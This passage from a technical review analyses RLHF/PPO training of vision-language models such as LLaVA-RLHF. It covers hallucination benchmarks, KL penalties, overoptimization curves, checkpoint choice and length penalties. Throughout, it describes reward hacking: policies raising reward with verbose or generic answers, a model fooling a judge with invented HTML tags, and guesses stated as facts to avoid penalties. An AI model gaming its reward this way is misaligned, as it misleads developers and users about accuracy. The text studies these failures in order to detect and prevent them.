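
Plain RLHF raised answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, by 7.1 points with the larger reward model and 1.5 points with the smaller one. With the larger reward model, the hallucination score did not change and accuracy on MMBench fell by 3.2 points.

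This pattern fits reward hacking, but all of these figures are benchmark scores. The paper doesn't plot reward during training, so LLaVA-Bench scores have to serve as a proxy for reward.

Fact-RLHF was the only variant to raise the MMHal-Bench score above the SFT model's, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs. Their more detailed results for the final models don't support that conclusion:

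| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench rate | Informativeness points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 7B | 86.3 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 7B | 94.1 | 2.05 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| SFT, 13B | 85.2 | 2.43 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, 13B | 95.6 | 2.53 | 0.57 | 1.25 |

The score rose for both model sizes, while the hallucination rate barely changed. The number of questions with hallucinations went from 64 to 65 out of 96 for the smaller model and from 53 to 55 for the larger one.

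The last column, which is not in the paper, explains how this can happen. On the rating scale, an answer without a hallucination gets 3 points more than an equally informative answer with one. The score is therefore

S = I + 3(1 − h)

where h is the hallucination rate and I is the average number of points for informativeness. Solving for I, with h taken from the whole question counts, gives the last column. PPO raised I by 0.32 at 7B and 0.16 at 13B, which accounts for the entire gain in the score. Supervised fine-tuning on the improved data had done far more for accuracy, cutting the rate from 0.76 to 0.67 at 7B and from 0.84 to 0.55 at 13B.

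Fact-RLHF may still have prevented damage. The paper doesn't list a hallucination rate for plain RLHF. If plain RLHF made answers more informative by the same 0.32 points, its unchanged MMHal-Bench score of 1.8 would imply that its hallucination rate rose by about 11 percentage points. That assumption could be wrong, but a flat score is compatible with more hallucination.

The scale also ranks an uninformative answer without a hallucination, which gets a 3, above the most informative answer with one, which gets a 2. A model that answered every question with "I can't tell" would score 3.0 with a hallucination rate of zero, ahead of LLaVA-RLHF's 2.53. This explains Sun and colleagues' warning about short or evasive answers.

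Generic content can score well too. One worked example in the judge's instructions is a long answer about air pollution, prompted by a photograph of a smokestack. Under these instructions, the answer counts as free of hallucination, and the judge should treat such analysis as a positive.

The judge's errors are also large compared with the differences being measured. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination, based on answers from two models. At a 6% error rate, GPT-4 would misjudge about six of 96 questions. The paper also lists the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA at 1.3 in the comparison of methods and at 1.55 in the detailed results, although its scores on the other three benchmarks match. That unexplained gap of 0.25 is nearly as large as the 0.29 that LLaVA-RLHF gained over the SFT model.

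### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure that needs no judge model. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) checks captions of photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people have labeled 80 types of everyday object. A program finds the object words in a caption, converts synonyms such as "player" to the matching type ("person"), and looks for that type in the image's labels and human-written captions. It then calculates

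CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

If ten captions mention 50 objects in total and 5 of those are hallucinated, CHAIRᵢ is 10% regardless of which captions contain the errors. CHAIRₛ is 20% if the errors are in two captions and 50% if they are in five.

Neither version of CHAIR detects errors in colour, count, position or text, or invented objects outside its 80 types. In LLaVA-RLHF's answer about the Houston airport, CHAIR would check the people, handbags and suitcases, but not the guessed name of the airport.

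Rohrbach and colleagues found an early case of reward and hallucination rising together. They used CHAIR, a measure of object hallucination, to compare captioning models before and after reinforcement learning that maximized CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. One model's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, while the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. That share also rose for two of the other four models, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The reward was a fixed formula and the algorithm was not PPO, so the case is only a precedent.

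Caption length is the main thing that can make CHAIR scores misleading. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* tested LLaVA-RLHF on 500 images with two limits on caption length. Recall here means object coverage, the share of the image's objects that the caption mentions.

| Limit | CHAIRₛ | CHAIRᵢ | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 43.6% | 10.5% | 78.0% |
| 64 tokens | 19.6% | 5.4% | 64.9% |

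The 2024 paper thus recorded a fall of more than half in the per-caption hallucination rate, with no change in the model's weights or its ability to recognize what was in an image. Shorter captions gave the model less room to make mistakes, but also less room to mention things that were there.

For this reason, *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) recommends reporting F1 beside both versions of CHAIR. F1 combines precision P (here 1 − CHAIRᵢ) and recall R:

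F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For LLaVA-RLHF, this gives about 83% at the long limit and 77% at the short one. F1 gets worse under the short limit although both CHAIR figures improve.

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports the same side effect from a method meant to reduce hallucination. Average caption length fell from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall from 0.78 to 0.70. With a 64-token limit on both models, the method still lowered CHAIRₛ from 28.0% to 21.5%, so shorter captions probably don't explain the whole improvement. But its captions were still much shorter than the baseline's under that limit, and the paper names a fully length-matched comparison with human ratings of quality as the most important missing control.

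The wording of the prompt also affects the measured hallucination rate, because it changes how much a model writes. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, asked a version of InstructBLIP to "Describe the image" and then to "Provide a description of the image". Average length dropped from 105 words to 10, and the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated dropped from 15.1% to 3.7%. Changing the prompt between testing the SFT model and testing the policy could therefore change the hallucination rate more than most training methods do.

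### Yes-or-no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) avoids this dependence on length and wording by replacing captions with direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE, has six questions about each of 500 COCO images, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. It comes in three versions of increasing difficulty, in which the absent objects are chosen at random, are common in the dataset, or often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

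POPE's main score is F1, which combines how often a "yes" is correct with how many of the real objects get a "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything finds all the real objects and is right half the time, for an F1 of 67%. The original LLaVA came close to doing this, answering "yes" 95% of the time on the random version and getting an F1 of 68.7%. The score therefore can't be interpreted without the share of "yes" answers.

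Sun and colleagues report that this share was lower in LLaVA-RLHF than in the SFT model, falling from 47.1% to 41.8% at 7B and from 41.9% to 39.0% at 13B. The correct share is 50%. F1 also fell, from 82.7% to 81.5% at 7B and from 82.8% to 81.9% at 13B.

The correct answer to half the questions is "yes", so these figures are enough to calculate both error rates. At 7B, the rate of wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from roughly 14% to 9%, while the rate of wrong "no" answers about visible objects rose from roughly 20% to 25%. The 13B model's error rates changed in the same directions, but by less. The policy therefore hallucinated less on these questions but missed more objects. F1 combines both changes, and it fell slightly.

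The policy became more cautious on yes/no questions but wrote longer and more elaborate answers to open questions. POPE can't detect this elaboration because it accepts only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Its questions also resemble the yes/no questions in the training prompts, for which Fact-RLHF used a rule-based reward, so POPE results may reveal little about other kinds of answers.

A bias toward answering "yes" or "no" can also make a model's visual perception look better or worse than it is. Yan and colleagues negated POPE's questions, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B answered "no" to nearly all of the negated questions. Its share of "yes" answers fell from 32.5% to 2.1%, and its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%.

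The answer key has errors too. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the questions marked "yes" should have been "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the questions marked "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous questions, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 dropped to tenth. They add that many models already answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, which leaves little room to measure progress.

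### Blind comparisons and outside tests

Sun and colleagues also asked three people to compare answers from the SFT model and LLaVA-RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Preferred answer | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 20 | 11 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 35 | 49 |
| Tie | 41 | 36 |

Excluding ties, LLaVA-RLHF won 64% of the comparisons at 7B and 82% at 13B. The 13B result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.022 for the 7B result, but this appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided sign test gives about 0.06.

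This is the best evidence that people preferred the new answers, which no automatic score can establish, but it is of little use for measuring hallucination. Sun and colleagues present the study as a check on helpfulness, and a single vote for the better answer doesn't show whether that answer was more accurate or fuller. People who couldn't easily verify a detail, such as the airport's name, may have credited the answer for including it.

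Two later papers tested LLaVA-RLHF independently. In the first, *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4 missed too many hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, where it works from incomplete descriptions, so they had people do the labeling. Their human-labeled test adds 50 detailed image descriptions to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions. The table gives the share of answers with any hallucination, both on the combined test and on MMHal-Bench alone; the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated in a separate captioning test similar to CHAIR; and the LLaVA-Bench score for complex reasoning questions.

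| Model | Combined test | MMHal-Bench | Objects | LLaVA-Bench, complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 80.8% | 70.8% | 29.5% | 96.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 22.6% | 95.2 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% | 65.6% | 18.9% | 111.4 |
| RLHF-V | 55.5% | 52.1% | 7.5% | 91.6 |
| GPT-4V | 45.9% | 31.3% | 7.3% | 106.7 |

LLaVA-RLHF had the highest complex reasoning score in the table, above GPT-4V's, but people found hallucinations in nearly three quarters of its answers. It also invented fewer objects than LLaVA 1.5, but more of its answers contained some kind of hallucination, so an object count alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for overall hallucination.

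The combined figures also give a rough estimate of how often LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in long answers. If the same labels went into both human-labeled columns, it hallucinated in 63 of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers and in 43 of the 50 detailed descriptions (86%).

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of PPO, because Yu and colleagues didn't test the SFT model that LLaVA-RLHF started from. The models in the table differ in their training data and, in some cases, their architecture. Yu and colleagues also promote their own competing method, a variant of DPO that learns from people's corrections of individual phrases.

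The second paper, *RLAIF-V* (2024), reran MMHal-Bench with GPT-4 as judge. LLaVA-RLHF scored 2.02 with a hallucination rate of 62.5%, compared with the 2.53 and 57% that Sun and colleagues had reported. Yu and colleagues' figure was 65.6%. On the same 96 questions, the three estimates for this model are equivalent to 55 hallucinated answers (Sun and colleagues), 60 (*RLAIF-V*) and 63 (Yu and colleagues). That range of eight answers is much larger than the change of one or two that Sun and colleagues measured between the SFT model and the policy.

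*RLAIF-V* also compared models' answers with GPT-4V's on a new set of open-ended instructions. LLaVA-RLHF won 17.2% of these comparisons on overall quality, slightly more than the 16.2% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5. On trustworthiness, it won 26.3%, against 36.9% for LLaVA 1.5. The set had only 99 instructions, but LLaVA-RLHF again did better on general quality than on accuracy, relative to LLaVA 1.5.

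### How far to trust the benchmarks

Yan and colleagues tested the benchmarks themselves on 20 versions of nine open models. They repeated each test, reworded its questions and compared its results with human labels. The figures are correlations across models, where 1 means perfect agreement. The middle row shows a captioning test that uses a CHAIR-type measure.

| Test | Repeated | Reworded | Against human labels |
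|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

POPE gives the same result every time but depends heavily on the form of the question. MMHal-Bench is less sensitive to rewording, but its judge is less consistent and agrees less with human opinion. Comparing one model before and after PPO is harder than these correlations suggest, because the 20 versions differ widely in quality and are easy to rank, whereas a policy and its SFT model may differ by only a few points.

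Yan and colleagues got closer to human labels, with a correlation of 0.96, by simplifying the judge's task. Instead of giving a rating, the judge first checks whether the main answer matches the known one, then counts any additional claims that contradict the image.

Scoring the main answer separately from additional claims is particularly useful for PPO, because problems are most likely to appear in the extra sentences. In one comparison, GLM-4V-9B and GPT-4o got the main answer wrong about equally often (32.1% and 33.0%), but GLM-4V-9B made twice as many false additional claims per answer (0.44 against 0.22). Grading only the main answer would have missed this difference.

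### Why reward can rise without accuracy

Even an excellent reward model would allow this divergence, because the reward combines helpfulness and accuracy into a single number, and PPO can trade one for the other.

Suppose an extra sentence of explanation earns b points for apparent helpfulness. It contains an invention with probability p, the reward model catches an invention with probability d, and each one it catches costs c points. Adding the sentence pays, before any KL penalty, whenever

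b > p · d · c

With b = 0.3, p = 0.2, d = 0.5 and c = 1, the expected penalty is 0.1 and the policy gains 0.2 points per sentence, although one sentence in five adds a hallucination. If the reward model caught every hallucination, the expected penalty would rise to 0.2, and the policy would still gain 0.1 points per sentence. Better detection helps, but it doesn't determine how to weigh helpfulness against errors.

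In an example from Yu and colleagues, LLaVA-RLHF was asked what time of day a photograph of a kitchen was taken. It correctly answered that it was daytime, then went on for three paragraphs, citing the bottles, cups, bowls and a potted plant as further evidence because people tend to use such things during the day. This reasoning is worthless, but the response's CHAIR score would not be penalized for it if those objects are in the picture.

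GPT-4 judges may also reward verbose answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both users and automated judges can favor them, and IXC-2.5-Chat's judged scores rose without its length filter. LLaVA-RLHF's gains on LLaVA-Bench were largest for complex reasoning questions, which invite general discussion. Scores on those questions rose from 95.0 to 109.5 at 7B and from 93.9 to 110.1 at 13B. The gains were 4.4 and 7.0 points on detailed description, which depends more on what is in the picture. When a benchmark shares a bias with the reward model, a higher score on it can't confirm that training worked.

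The rest of the divergence comes from longer answers making more claims. With an independent error rate of e per claim, the chance of at least one error among n claims is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 20 claims has an 88% chance. Precision is 90% in both cases. The longer answer contains an average of 18 true claims instead of 9, so it may well be more useful.

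Claims later in an answer also tend to be less reliable, though the effect can be modest. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that hallucination rose from 33.1% to 37.0% as the maximum answer length increased from 128 to 1,024.

The same arithmetic is a partial defense of LLaVA-RLHF. If the number of claims per answer doubles from 10 to 20, the error rate per claim has to fall from 10% to about 5% to keep the share of answers with at least one error at 65%. A flat hallucination rate on longer answers could therefore mean that individual claims became more accurate.

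The captioning results from 2024 are weak evidence for this. At the 512-token limit, LLaVA-RLHF's captions were about a fifth longer than those of a LLaVA model trained without RLHF, but 10.5% of the objects they mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 12.9% for the other model. Although longer, they also covered slightly fewer of the real objects (78.0% against 80.3%). The comparison model was not LLaVA-RLHF's starting point, and nobody has published claim counts for that pair, so it is unknown whether PPO made LLaVA-RLHF's individual claims more or less accurate.

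### A minimum set of measurements

A developer can avoid most of these ambiguities by measuring the SFT model and the trained policy side by side, with the same prompts, sampling settings and token limit, and reporting the following:

| Measurement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Average reward on prompts held out from training | Nobody can tell whether reward and accuracy parted |
| Share of answers with any hallucination, including wrong attributes, counts, positions and text | An object count hides the other errors |
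| Share of claims that are hallucinated | Longer answers look less accurate than they are |
| Coverage of the image's content | Leaving things out looks like accuracy |
| Average length and number of claims per answer | A change in length looks like a change in eyesight |
| Share of answers that are evasive or mostly generic | Saying nothing scores well |
| Yes/no accuracy, separately for present and absent objects | A habit of saying "no" looks like caution |
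| Blind human preference, with separate votes for accuracy and helpfulness | A fuller answer wins whether or not it is true |

A judge model can do most of the hallucination counting, provided that people check a sample of its labels against the images for both the SFT model and the PPO policy. If the judge misses more errors in fluent, detailed answers, it will make the policy look more accurate than it is, and checking only the SFT model's answers won't reveal this.

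The developer can control for length by sampling several answers to each prompt from both models and pairing those with similar token counts. This shows whether the policy is more accurate at a given length. The unmatched results are still necessary because users will get answers at whatever length the model produces.

The test also has to be large enough. With 96 answers per model and a hallucination rate near two thirds, a difference must be at least about 19 percentage points for a standard comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 67% to 60%, the test needs about 740 answers per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same questions and the analysis compares them question by question.

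## Limiting how far the policy moves and choosing a checkpoint

These measurements are most useful while PPO is still running, when a developer can respond to signs that the policy has started to exploit the reward model. The developer can strengthen the KL penalty to keep the policy closer to the SFT model, or stop training and go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy's weights).

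### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

For a given image I and prompt x, one policy maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

π\*(y | I, x) = SFT(y | I, x) · exp(r(I, x, y) / β) / Z

SFT(y | I, x) is the SFT model's probability of writing answer y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is negative unless π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

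Z cancels when we compare two answers, so their odds change by the same factor as before, exp(Δr/β), where Δr is now the difference in reward between them. At a β of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Suppose the SFT model writes "an airport in Houston" three times as often as it guesses the airport's full name, and the reward model scores the guess 0.2 higher. The guess then goes from 25% of these answers to 71% and becomes the policy's usual answer, even though a reward difference of 0.2 means that the reward model gives it only a 55% chance of being preferred.

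The formula includes the reward but not whether the answer is correct. If the sign in the photograph did show the airport's name, the full name would deserve its 0.2-point advantage, and its odds would grow by the same factor. Raising β to 0.2 would reduce that factor to 2.7 whether or not the advantage was deserved.

The penalty can favor hallucination, because it measures distance from an SFT model that already hallucinates. If a policy always gives an answer that has probability q under the SFT model, its penalty is β · log(1/q). Suppose β is 0.1 and, for a photo of an unreadable café sign, the SFT model gives one particular name 40% of the time and answers that the sign is unreadable 1% of the time. The penalty is then 0.09 points for always giving that name and 0.46 for always answering that the sign is unreadable. The reward model has to score the honest answer more than 0.37 points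 higher for the honest policy to earn the higher total reward.

A developer can't tell from the size of the KL divergence whether the policy is hacking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a study of text-only models, analyzes what happens when a reward model mixes up which answers get which scores. For a given β, these errors don't change the KL divergence at the optimum, but the damage they do depends on which answers they affect. When they affect the highest-scoring answers, the policy may do well at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. A reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate divergence. A developer should therefore check the reward model on the highest-scoring of many sampled answers, not only on random pairs.

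*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the loss from optimizing an imperfect reward depends on 1/β and the reward's mean squared error. The result assumes that errors average out across reward models. It is therefore least informative about shared errors, such as a preference for long or confident answers, which don't average out and are the main concern here.

### The settings behind LLaVA-RLHF

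Sun and colleagues kept the KL coefficient constant and ran PPO for a fixed number of passes over the prompts.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.1 |
| Training length | About 500 PPO steps (four passes over the data) |
| Batch size per PPO step | 512 |
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵, followed by cosine decay |
| Maximum gradient norm | 1 |
| LoRA rank | 64, in attention and feed-forward layers |

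Several of these settings restrain the policy indirectly. Cosine decay makes the updates smaller towards the end of training, gradient clipping limits any single update, and the LoRA rank limits how complex a change to each weight matrix can be. These limits apply to useful and harmful changes alike. Sun and colleagues don't list separate settings for plain RLHF, so it presumably had the same restraints, but its results still fitted the pattern of reward hacking.

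The KL coefficient β is also hard to reuse. Doubling every reward score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Reward models differ in how widely their scores spread, and adding rule-based rewards changes the spread too.

Sun and colleagues used 500 held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training the reward model, but they give no rule for choosing the policy checkpoint. They don't report hallucination at intermediate steps, so it is unknown whether an earlier checkpoint would have been more accurate.

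### How true reward rises and falls

The classic measurements of overoptimization come from text-only models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then ran PPO against the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This formula fitted the gold score:

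R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) Setting the derivative a − b log d − b to zero puts the peak at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to 1.10 at a divergence of 80 and to zero at about 148. If b were 0.5, the peak would come at a divergence of only 7.4. A safe KL limit for one reward model may therefore be far too loose for another.

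The formula also implies that stopping too late is worse than stopping too early. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain at half the peak's d and 61% at twice the peak's d, whatever the values of a and b. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. Halving the ideal training time would then lose much less of the gain than doubling it.

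In these experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, finding a good policy by saving checkpoints from one run takes less compute than repeating the run with several values of β.

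Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help, but the benefit may grow only slowly as comparisons are added. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Based on their theory, they recommend a KL limit that grows with the logarithm itself, so doubling LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 comparisons would raise the limit by only about 0.7. They tested this by selecting or reweighting sampled text answers, not with PPO, which moves much further in KL divergence for the same gain.

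The curve is a useful description, but it doesn't fit every run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO-type methods, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other possible shapes, including steady improvement and immediate decline. True reward may also stay flat, leaving no clear peak at which to stop training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a text model's measured reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training on legal reasoning, while its true reward stayed near zero.

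All of these curves come from text-only models. Nobody seems to have published a plot of true quality against KL divergence for a vision-language model during PPO, so we don't know at what divergence a model like LLaVA-RLHF typically starts to get worse.

### A collapse and a controlled run

In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how PPO can fail without a KL penalty. They trained a 124-million-parameter text model on arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 2, 3, 4 and 6 to make 24. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of the types it had trained on. When they then used PPO with a learned reward model and no KL penalty, accuracy quickly fell to zero. The reward model gave 4.20 to a solution that reached 23 instead of 24, not far below the 6.03 it gave a correct one.

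The highest-scoring of the paper's six sample solutions, at 8.92, contains "7-7=1". The paper also lists it as fully correct, so the supposedly exact checker may have been flawed too.

The KL penalty was either so strong that the model stopped learning or so weak that accuracy dropped. The researchers replaced it with a rule based on the SFT model's top-p vocabulary, the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. Any answer with a token outside that set received a reward of −40. With this rule and the learned reward, accuracy improved for about 2,500 PPO steps, then fell below its starting level. With exact rewards, accuracy kept improving, which suggests that the reward model caused the decline. For images, neither the top-p rule nor a KL penalty would do much to discourage mentions of objects that the SFT model often invents, because it already gives their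 names high probability.

With a constant KL coefficient, the policy's final divergence from the starting model depends on the reward. The alternative is to set a target divergence and adjust the coefficient during training, raising it when the divergence is above the target and lowering it when the divergence is below. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, training the vision-language model InstructBLIP using PPO with an initial coefficient of 0.1 and a target of 0.05. Their penalty applies to each token. If the target is also per token, it would add up to a divergence of about 4 over a caption of 81 tokens, their average length. Targets from different papers are comparable only if both measure KL per token or both measure it per answer.

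Nguyen and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed near its target and that reward did not collapse. With a reward for naming the right objects, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, while object coverage barely changed, from 71.3% to 70.2%. They chose the checkpoint based on validation performance and evaluated it on a separate test set.

This is the closest available example of controlled PPO for a vision-language model, but it comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't compare training with and without the KL penalty. The improvement may be due more to the reward than to the KL penalty. When the researchers rewarded only the avoidance of wrong objects, coverage fell to 20.6%, even though the KL control was apparently the same.

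### Penalizing sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restrain the policy without tying it to the SFT model. They argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy would make the reward drop steeply. Their method therefore maximizes

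J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate.

They tested it on text-only models with a variant of GRPO. The first column shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano judged a 3-billion-parameter model's answers better than reference answers. The second shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics after training against a weak judge model.

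| Training | Win rate | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 67.8% |

The judge's instructions included the correct answer to each mathematics problem, but models still learned to exploit the judge when training was unrestrained. A smaller model's outputs fooled it with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. Giving a reward model the facts, as Fact-RLHF does with captions, may therefore not prevent reward hacking on its own.

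In the unrestrained runs, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. Recording the norm takes little compute and needs no labels, so it could serve as an early warning. Ackermann and colleagues caution that their method, gradient regularization, may favor regions that are flat but wrong, where the norm could mislead. They didn't observe this on text, but it is a serious concern for images. If a reward model can't read a sign, replacing one invented name with another leaves the score unchanged, so the region is flat even though both names are wrong. Nobody appears to have tested gradient regularization on hallucination in vision-language models.

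### Choosing a checkpoint by hallucination

The KL divergence and the gradient norm can tell a developer when to look more closely, but the decision to stop should depend on hallucination measured on held-out images. Suppose a run produces the following figures:

| PPO step | Reward | Hallucinated claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 0.0 | 14% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 12% | 56% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 11% | 57% |
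| 300 | 1.3 | 11% | 57% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 13% | 57% |
| 500 | 1.6 | 16% | 56% |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would select step 500, the least accurate policy in the table. A better rule is to exclude any checkpoint that has clearly lower coverage than the SFT model or gives evasive or generic answers more often, then choose the one with the lowest share of hallucinated claims, taking the earlier one when checkpoints are nearly tied. This rule selects step 200 here. Training can stop once the share has been clearly above its best value for two checks in a row, even if reward is still rising. The developer should also compare the checkpoints with the SFT model and keep that model if none beats it.

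A checkpoint is clearly better only if its lead is larger than sampling error would explain. If ten checkpoints all hallucinate in 60% of answers and each is tested on a separate sample of 200, the best-scoring one will appear about 5 points better than it is, just by luck. Testing every checkpoint on the same images reduces this noise, and a final test on images that weren't used to choose the checkpoint removes the bias from the reported result. A developer who selects checkpoints on MMHal-Bench therefore can't also use it as the final test.

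## Penalizing length

A length penalty targets one known exploit, whereas the KL penalty and early stopping limit useful and harmful changes alike. The length penalty deducts reward for every token, so an extra sentence raises the total reward only if it adds more than is deducted for its tokens.

### The penalty in LLaVA-RLHF

For an answer of n tokens, Sun and colleagues add this term to the reward in Fact-RLHF:

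k · n / 896

The maximum answer length is 896 tokens, and the coefficient k depends on the question type. The pairwise loss relates a gap in reward to the odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, so the size of the penalty can be judged in terms of those odds.

| Question type | k | Effect of 100 extra tokens | Preference odds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −1.12 | 3 to 1 |
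| Detailed description | −40 | −4.46 | 87 to 1 |
| Complex reasoning | +2.5 | +0.28 | none |

On a general question, 100 extra tokens increase the reward after the length penalty only if the reward model gives the longer answer at least a 75% chance of being preferred. For a detailed description, the threshold is about 99%. Annotators agreed with one another only 69% of the time, so few pairs of answers can reach that threshold.

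As printed, the coefficient for complex reasoning rewards longer answers. Sun and colleagues don't explain why. They may have wanted fuller explanations for these questions, or the sign may be a misprint. If the sign is correct, training rewarded longer answers on the type of question where LLaVA-RLHF made its largest gains in GPT-4's ratings.

Incomplete answers lose a further 8 points. The paper doesn't define "incomplete", but it probably means that the answer reached the token limit before the model ended it. Such an answer would lose 18 points in total on a general question and 48 on a description. On a complex reasoning question it would lose 5.5, so the policy can't gain from the bonus by writing until it reaches the limit. Hugging Face's PPO trainer has a similar setting for answers without an end marker, and its example command sets the penalty to 1.

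The general penalty is weak enough to allow much longer answers. LLaVA-RLHF's answer about the Houston airport was 51 words longer than the SFT model's. At about 1.3 tokens per word, those extra words would lower the reward in training by 0.74 points. A 68% preference for the longer answer by the reward model could offset that.

All these odds assume that the penalty and the reward model's raw score are on the same scale when training adds them. Sun and colleagues normalize the advantages across each batch, but only after adding the penalty, so this rescales both terms equally. Normalizing the reward model's scores before adding the penalty would change the odds. If raw scores had a standard deviation of 2 and training rescaled it to 1, a penalty of 1.12 would offset 2.24 raw points, and the break-even odds would rise from 3:1 to about 9:1.

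The paper doesn't mention any such rescaling. Anyone reusing the coefficients should check the RLHF training code, available on the LLaVA-RLHF project's code page, to see how it processes scores before adding the penalty. Other software needs the same check. The training framework Swift, for example, has an option to normalize rewards during PPO. It is off by default, and a coefficient tuned with it off may not have the same effect with it on.

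### A true sentence costs as much as a false one

A length penalty reduces hallucination only indirectly, because it counts tokens without checking them. Its effect depends on what the reward model already detects. The earlier rule for when an extra sentence pays compared its apparent helpfulness, b, with the expected cost of a detected invention, p · d · c. With a length cost of ℓ, the sentence pays only if

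b > p · d · c + ℓ

With the same values as before (b = 0.3, p = 0.2, d = 0.5 and c = 1), the sentence earns a net 0.2 points without a length penalty. If it has 20 tokens, the penalty on a general question is 0.22, which lowers the net to −0.02 and removes the incentive to include it. A sentence of the same length about something plainly visible, with no risk of invention, still earns 0.3 − 0.22 = 0.08 points, so the incentive to include it remains.

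On a detailed description, the same 20 tokens reduce the reward by 0.89 points, so adding either sentence lowers the total reward. If the reward model detects no hallucinations, d is zero and both sentences are worth 0.3 points before the length penalty, so no coefficient can favor one over the other. A length penalty therefore works best with a reward model that detects at least some hallucinations, and it can't replace one.

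The length penalty also applies to hedges. A ten-token warning that a sign is too blurred to read reliably incurs a penalty of 0.11 points on a general question and 0.45 on a description. The policy avoids this penalty by stating its guess as a fact.

### What the published comparison leaves open

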